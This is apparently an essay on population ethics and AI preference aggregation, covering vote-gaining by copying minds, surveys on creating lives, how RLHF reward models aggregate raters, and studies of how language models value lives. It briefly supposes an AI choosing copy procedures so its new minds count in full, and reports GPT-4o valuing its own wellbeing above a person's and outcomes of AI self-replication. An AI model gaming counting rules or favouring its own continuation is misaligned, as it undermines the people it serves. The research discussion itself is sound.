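Software makes it even harder to distinguish existing beings from new ones. If the original program keeps running while a copy starts elsewhere, we might call only the copy new. But if the AI stops the original and starts two copies at once, nothing distinguishes one copy from the other. An AI could get its new minds counted in full by choosing whichever procedure made them count as existing ones.

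#### Copying as a way to gain votes

Copying also affects whose preferences go into the aggregate. Suppose the ten people of A vote on how to use a piece of land, and six want a forest while four want a city. One of the four makes three copies of herself, and the city wins seven to six. Her opponents can respond by copying themselves, and the result then depends on who can make the most copies. Adding up utilities has the same weakness, because each copy adds another set of preferences to the sum.

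The AI could keep to a fixed list of the ten original people, but then the copies, like future people, would matter only if someone on the list cared about them. It could instead give a person and her copies one vote to share. That works well on the day of copying, when they all want the same thing. Twenty years later they may have different friends, jobs and opinions, but each would still have a quarter of a vote.

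The AI could also separate votes from welfare. It would count every mind's welfare in full when deciding how to treat it, but wouldn't give anyone extra votes for making copies. This removes the direct incentive to make copies for political power. However, somebody could still direct resources towards people like herself by creating minds that the AI has to look after. To prevent that, whoever creates a mind might have to provide for it from her own share, as parents are expected to.

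#### Creating preferences in existing people

An AI can create new preferences to satisfy by changing those of beings who already exist. The philosopher Richard Arneson imagined a pill that would replace a man's desires, including those about his marriage, his friends and his work, with desires that are easy to satisfy. The pill would raise his lifetime welfare, yet he doesn't want to take it. If the AI simply adds up how well people's preferences are satisfied, it should give him the pill anyway. Giving existing beings full weight doesn't protect him, because he exists both before and after taking the pill.

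Some people respond by extending Narveson's slogan to preferences. On this *preference-affecting view*, it is good to satisfy the preferences people have, but not to create new ones just to satisfy them, so the new desires can't make up for the ones the pill destroyed. Critics object that replacing preferences sometimes seems good, as when parents help a child develop new interests. A defender can answer that the child was already disposed to enjoy those things, or cares about her own well-being, so the new interests serve preferences she already had. The AI would still need to distinguish discovering what somebody is disposed to like from changing it.

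### What people say about creating lives

If existing people are to decide how valuable it is to create others, it helps to know their views. The psychologist Lucius Caviola and three colleagues studied these views in nine experiments with 5,776 participants in total.

In two of the experiments, participants considered adding one person, either happy or unhappy, to a world. They rated how this changed the world's overall value on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. The original world had a million people in one experiment. In the other, it had either nobody or ten billion people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy.

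On average, participants rated the world as better with an extra happy person and worse with an extra unhappy one. Both ratings were about equally far from the neutral point of 4, so the participants as a group followed neither Narveson's slogan nor the procreation asymmetry. This counts against setting the value of creating people at zero on the grounds that ordinary people are neutral about it.

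The ratings were further from 4 when the original world was empty than when it had ten billion people. Participants may have thought that each additional life mattered less in a larger population. But they were rating the world as a whole, so they may instead have valued the new life equally in both cases and seen little change in the larger world because one person is a tiny part of ten billion.

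The researchers found a different asymmetry when they asked about mixed populations. Participants generally thought that a population needed more happy people than unhappy ones to be good overall, even when the happiness and suffering were equally intense. The asymmetry was much stronger in an earlier pilot study, in which 172 people said how many happy people a new world would need, alongside ten who suffered, before they would push a button to create it. The median answer was 1,000. Answers about creating lives may therefore depend heavily on whether people are asked to rate a world or to be responsible for creating it.

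Other experiments tested whether people care about total or average welfare. Participants preferred a higher total when the averages were equal, and a higher average when the totals were equal. When the two conflicted, most of their answers fell in between. Their concern for averages sometimes led them to prefer adding unhappy people to a world where everyone was even unhappier. Asking them to think carefully moved them towards favouring the higher total. The researchers regard their work as descriptive and warn against basing policy directly on such answers, since most participants had probably never considered these questions.

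#### Did participants think only about the new person?

A critic doubted that participants had answered the intended question. In his experience, it is very hard to get anyone to think about the value of a new life apart from its effects on parents and society. A participant might approve of an extra happy person because happy people are good company, and disapprove of an unhappy one because she would need help.

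Caviola replied that the pattern also appeared when the original world was empty, so there was nobody else to help or burden. This answers the worry about parents and neighbours well, but people may have other reasons to like the idea of adding a happy person to an empty world. They may find a world without people bleak, or imagine humanity starting again. Neither would give them a reason to create the second billion.

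Two experts later evaluated the paper. One rated it highly but was only weakly confident in the finding that people reject neutrality and the asymmetry. The other was moderately favourable but questioned whether choices between imaginary populations reveal what people value.

The main findings also lack the comparison that a designer of our rule would need. We could ask separate groups how much it would be worth to save a thousand existing people, save two thousand, create a thousand or create two thousand. If answers doubled for rescues but rose much less for creation, people would be treating the two differently. If they rose equally little for both, the same insensitivity to numbers would probably explain both results, and it would be hard to call one an error and the other a preference.

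## How current AI systems aggregate people and count lives

Developers of today's language models rarely choose an aggregation rule, but they end up with one when they train a model on many people's judgements together. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of the links between machine learning and voting theory, concludes that every method of learning from preferences implicitly defines a collective decision rule.

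### Fitting one reward to many raters

The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then trains a *reward model*, which gives each answer a number r, on the assumption that a rater picks answer a over answer b with probability

e^(r(a)) / (e^(r(a)) + e^(r(b))).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the rewards until they make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

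The formula gives each answer a single reward, regardless of who the rater was. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects raters' choices but isn't given to the reward model. They prove that, when there is hidden context and raters compare every pair equally often, the fitted rewards rank answers by *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons an answer wins. At the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins roughly equals its actual number, so an answer with more wins gets a higher reward, however strongly the raters who preferred other answers felt.

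Suppose 60% of raters have one set of utilities for three answers and 40% have another:

| Answer | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 40% | Average utility | Comparisons won | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 | 6.8 | 60% | 0 |
| Y | 2 | 4 | 2.8 | 70% | 0.31 |
| W | 1 | 3 | 1.8 | 20% | −1.24 |

X has by far the highest average utility, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But Y gets the highest reward because everyone prefers it to W. If the developer had never included W, X would have come first. X would also come first if all the raters who want it falsely claimed to prefer W to Y, because Y would then win only 40% of its comparisons. Siththaranjan and his co-authors warn that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

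A better algorithm wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the choices don't contain enough information. If the 40% valued Y at 40 instead of 4, they would make the same choices, but Y would be the best answer, with an average utility of 17.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from choices like these. The learned order does match the order of average utilities under some conditions, for example when the hidden differences between raters amount to the same kind of random noise for every answer.

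Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The few who need the grant would benefit greatly from hearing about it, but RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less.

Borda count in effect replaces each rater's utilities with her ranking of the answers and then averages the rankings. This makes it a kind of normalisation, like those Armstrong considered, although the developer may not know that the training includes one. It can be useful because it stops a few people with extreme preferences from deciding everything, but in the Pell Grant case it removes the information that matters most, which is how strongly each rater prefers one answer to another.

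Siththaranjan and his co-authors suggest estimating a range of rewards for each answer, so that developers can see where hidden context matters. They tested this on a dataset in which raters judged half the pairs of answers for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves preferred the harmful answer in 25.1% of tests with prompts designed to trick a chatbot. They then scored each answer near the bottom of its range. Like a smooth minimum, this score depends mostly on the least favourable judgements. It reduced the rate to 13.4% in the better of two versions, while accuracy at picking the more helpful answer fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

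### How much average utility can be lost

Real raters are inconsistent, and their inconsistency reveals something about how strongly they feel. Someone with a slight preference picks the answer she prefers a little more than half the time, and someone with a strong preference picks it almost always. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much a training method can still lose. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and assume that she picks x over y with probability

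1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))).

The number β sets how reliably people choose what they prefer. The *distortion* of a method is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers.

Suppose β = 5 and 20% of users get a utility of 1 from answer K and 0 from any other answer. The other 80% get 0 from K and 0.1 from every other answer. K's average utility is 0.2, and each other answer's is 0.08. Yet every answer, including K, wins almost exactly half its comparisons. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can identify K as the best answer, and a method that guesses will usually choose an answer with only 40% of K's average utility.

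This happens because choices understate how strong the strongest preferences are. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the probability of choosing K only four times as far from 50%. Similarly, the amounts people said they would pay for birds and lives rose less than proportionally with the numbers involved. That compression was in people's answers, whereas here it comes from asking only which option is better.

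When each user makes one comparison and β is large, a worst-case loss of about β/2 is unavoidable. *Nash learning from human feedback*, an alternative to RLHF, achieves this limit. It searches for a mixture of answers that wins at least half its comparisons against any other mixture the model could produce, rather than giving each answer a reward. RLHF's worst-case loss is at least about β for large β when nothing restricts the model's choice of answers, and it can grow exponentially with β when the model has to stay close to its earlier behaviour. This can happen if raters mostly compared two answers with a third and rarely with each other. The rewards for those two answers then reflect how each did against the third, which is a poor guide if the model can't choose the third and has to choose between the first two.

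These are worst cases rather than measurements of real chatbots. But the same calculation applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a single Bradley-Terry model to its users' votes. Gölz and colleagues show that the leaderboard's top-ranked language model could, in principle, be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

### When everyone agrees

Average utility is a disputed standard. A less controversial one is *Pareto optimality*: if every rater prefers one answer to another, the reward model should score it higher. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that standard reward learning can fail even this standard when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer.

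A small case shows how. All raters value accuracy. In addition, 70% like a formal style, and 30% dislike it so much that it matters more to them than accuracy. They compare four answers, each pair equally often:

| Answer | Formality | Accuracy | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 0.46 |
| R | 2 | 1 | 1.081 |
| S | 2 | 1.01 | 1.079 |

Everybody prefers S to R, because S is slightly more accurate and otherwise the same. But the best fit weights formality at 0.62 per point and accuracy at −0.17 per point, so it ranks S below R.

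Every pair except R and S has the same 70% majority, which would require the same gap in reward for each. These gaps can't all be equal because the gap from P to R is the sum of the gaps from P to Q and from Q to R, so both of these have to shrink. Two comparisons (Q with R and Q with S) keep the Q-to-R gap from shrinking, but only one does so for the P-to-Q gap, so the P-to-Q gap shrinks more. Moving from P to Q adds a point of formality and a point of accuracy, while moving from Q to R adds only a point of formality. A weighted sum can therefore make the P-to-Q gap smaller than the Q-to-R gap only by giving accuracy a negative weight.

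A reward model that could give every answer its own number would not make this mistake, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. Real reward models are somewhere in between, because they compute complex features of the text and then add them up. Ge and colleagues also require that if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the reward model should reproduce that ranking when it can. Pooled training fails this requirement, as answer X in the earlier example shows. They design a rule that meets both standards, based on how many other answers each answer beats in a majority vote.

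Researchers have since looked for fixes closer to ordinary practice. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates the two standards less often than the usual fit, on synthetic and real preference data. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) keeps the usual kind of training and investigates larger reward models and better comparison data. It proves that a reward model that is a weighted sum respects unanimous preferences if the compared answers differ equally often in every direction and always by the same amount. The four answers above are far from meeting this idealised condition.

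### Training for the least satisfied group

Another option is to change the rule deliberately. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that a single pooled reward must leave a gap between what a group wants and what it gets, and that the minimum gap grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the raters shrinks. Their method has two stages:

1. Assign each rater to whichever of several reward models best predicts her choices, refit each reward model to its own raters, and repeat until the groups settle.
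2. Train the language model in rounds. In each round, find the group with the lowest expected reward and adjust the model to raise it.

The first test of max-min training used GPT-2, with 80% of the preference data favouring positive film reviews and 20% favouring short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority. Max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short.

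For a larger test with the language model Tulu2-7B, GPT-4 played the raters. The researchers first checked how often a single pooled reward model predicted each group's choices:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1 in the training data, the reward model predicted the minority's preferences less accurately than chance. After training on one of the three datasets, the max-min model beat the original Tulu2-7B in 57.5% of comparisons by the majority's standard and 60% by the minority's. A model trained on the 10 to 1 pool scored 55.1% and 45.1%. But the researchers say they learned the separate rewards from evenly split groups, so the fairest comparison is probably with the 1 to 1 pool, which scored 56.0%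 and 52.0%. With 50 test prompts, that difference is only weak evidence.

Max-min training also has a problem of principle that more data on choices won't remove. Raters' choices determine only the differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward for one group changes none of its predicted choices but may change which group counts as worst off. Comparing Ann's scale with Bob's in Harsanyi's theorem raises the same difficulty. Because max-min training ignores group size, a group with 1% of the raters can determine the model's behaviour. *MPO* (2025) relates the method to training on a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, with the weights chosen to make the result as low as possible, and notes practical limitations of both.

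### How language models compare lives

Training on pooled judgements affects everything a model does, including how it answers questions about life and death. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the resulting values by asking models which of two outcomes they would prefer, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. The model had to reply with a single letter. The researchers asked each question in both orders and usually ten times, because a model that always picks "A" may be indifferent between the outcomes.

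They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen so that the probability of picking x over y is close to

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The main experiments used 500 outcomes and 23 models. These included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2 and open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families, none of which is now among the leading models. Larger models fitted the formula better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a circle in which the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x.

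For quantities, such as N lives in some country, they fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b.

This is the logarithmic pattern described earlier. These utilities come from how consistently a model picks one option over another, so the curve may mean only that a model chooses 2,000 lives over 1,000 about as reliably as 20 over 10, not that it cares less about each further life. We would learn more from offering the model the earlier choice between 1,000 lives for certain and an even chance of 10,000.

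#### Exchange rates

The researchers calculated how many lives of one kind a model treated as equal to one life of another by finding the numbers at which the two curves have equal utility. GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives one atheist life. They also implied that GPT-4o's own wellbeing was worth more than that of a middle-class American. If someone asks GPT-4o directly whether it prefers one country's people to another's, its answer may be no.

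The exchange rate depends on how strongly a model responds to numbers as well as on how it compares groups. If two groups' curves have the same slope a, but one group's constant b is 0.7 higher, the exchange rate is e^(0.7/a). One life in the favoured group is then worth about two in the other if the slope is 1, and about ten if the slope is 0.3. A mild bias combined with a weak response to numbers can therefore look like an extreme bias.

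If the slopes differ, no single exchange rate holds between the two groups. Suppose the first group's curve is ln N and the second's is 0.8 ln N + 1. One life in the second group is worth 2.7 in the first, but a thousand lives in the second are worth 683 in the first. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions to get one figure, and leave out groups whose utilities don't fit the curve closely.

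#### Do the exchange rates measure anything stable?

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) argues that forcing GPT-4o to choose creates its preference for some lives over others. The model showed this preference when it had to rate pairs of countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option. On a five-point scale with a neutral middle, it consistently rated lives as equal regardless of nationality.

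This objection is serious, but it may not explain everything. If GPT-4o used nationality only to break ties, it would still save ten Americans over one Japanese person. A rate of ten to one would require the model to disregard numbers to some extent too. A neutral option also lets a model give the acceptable answer without revealing what it would do if it had to choose.

Mazeika and his co-authors found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same across seven languages, different wordings and labels, and prompts that also contained unrelated software logs. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's deployment context changes how it ranks countries, which casts doubt on treating such rankings as fixed properties of the model. Rankings also differ between models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model put saving 1,000 Christians slightly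 above saving 1,000 atheists, the opposite of GPT-4o's order, and put saving 60 giraffes above saving one human.

That study also tested whether the utilities affect behaviour. Judges compared the work models produced for high-utility and low-utility outcomes, without knowing which outcome was at stake. Models did not reliably do better work for the outcomes they ranked higher, even though the gaps in utility were large. *Utility Engineering* had reported that the largest models named their highest-utility option in over 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The two findings are compatible, because naming a favourite is much closer to the original test than working harder for a preferred outcome is.

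Models may be even less reliable for learning what people want. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to estimate how much a person would pay for various items. If someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, she should need $10 to accept the second in place of the first. The models' estimates broke such rules so often that no single utility function could summarise them. A synthesis like Armstrong's that used a model to fill in people's preferences would therefore get different utilities depending on how the questions were phrased.

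#### Sensitivity to numbers

Other recent experiments more closely resemble the studies of scope insensitivity in people. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) asked ten models to rate how gains and losses of £0.20 to £12 would feel. Nine of the models had been trained further after their initial training. When these nine rated one amount at a time, their ratings grew as a power of the amount, with exponents between 0.01 and 0.37. With an exponent of 0.37, ten times as much money multiplies the rating by about 2.3, while with an exponent of 0.01 it makes almost no difference. These ratings are about small sums of money, so they don't show that the same models would respond as weakly to numbers of lives.

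*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested how models respond to numbers of lives. Given a dilemma in text, models such as GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-VL-8B became more willing to sacrifice some people as the ratio of lives saved to lives lost improved. When the dilemma was presented as an image, this effect nearly vanished in these two models, though it held up better in a Gemini model. A model's response to numbers can therefore depend on the format of the question, much as people's did. The analysis considers only the ratio, treating two people saved for one lost the same as four saved for two lost, so it cannot show whether twice as many lives count for twice as much.

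Developers who want to correct a model's values need another aggregation rule. Mazeika and his co-authors retrained Llama-3.1-8B to match a simulated citizens' assembly. A larger Llama model played six citizens for each question, with profiles based on US census data, and the smaller model learned to reproduce how their votes divided. Its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Each simulated citizen had one vote, so a strong preference counted no more than a weak one.

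### Raters compare answers, not populations

Borda count, Nash learning and max-min training combine the judgements of a fixed group of raters. With a fixed group, ranking answers by total utility gives the same order as ranking them by average utility, so using any of these methods doesn't require choosing between the total view and the average view.

Suppose raters compare an answer advising an AI to turn A into Z with one advising it to leave A alone, and 70% pick the second. The reward model learns to favour that advice. It learns the raters' opinions of Z, so the welfare of the 990 extra people affects the reward only if the raters considered it. If another prompt describes a version of Z with a billion people, the reward model extrapolates from whatever features the texts share, without a principle for how much each extra life should add. Max-min training doesn't help, because it protects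 the raters who like the answers least, and they need not be the people with the worst lives in the world an answer recommends.

The experiments on lives have the same limit. An exchange rate between American and Japanese lives compares people who already exist, and the curve for N lives saved doesn't measure the value of creating N lives. The closest *Utility Engineering* comes to creation is a set of outcomes in which an AI replicates itself. The researchers scored each outcome by how similar the copies were to the original and how much the outcome helped the AI reproduce. The models' utilities were moderately correlated with these scores, but the scores didn't include how well the copies' lives would go or what existing people would lose.

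Researchers could ask models the four questions suggested earlier for people, about saving existing beings and creating new ones. If a model valued rescue in proportion to the number saved but gave each additional new being less weight, its answers would match what the diminishing curve for new beings assumes. However, the model would probably have learned this pattern from the people who wrote its training texts and rated its answers, few of whom have thought much about creating populations, so the result would be poor evidence of how much the 990 lives in Z should count.
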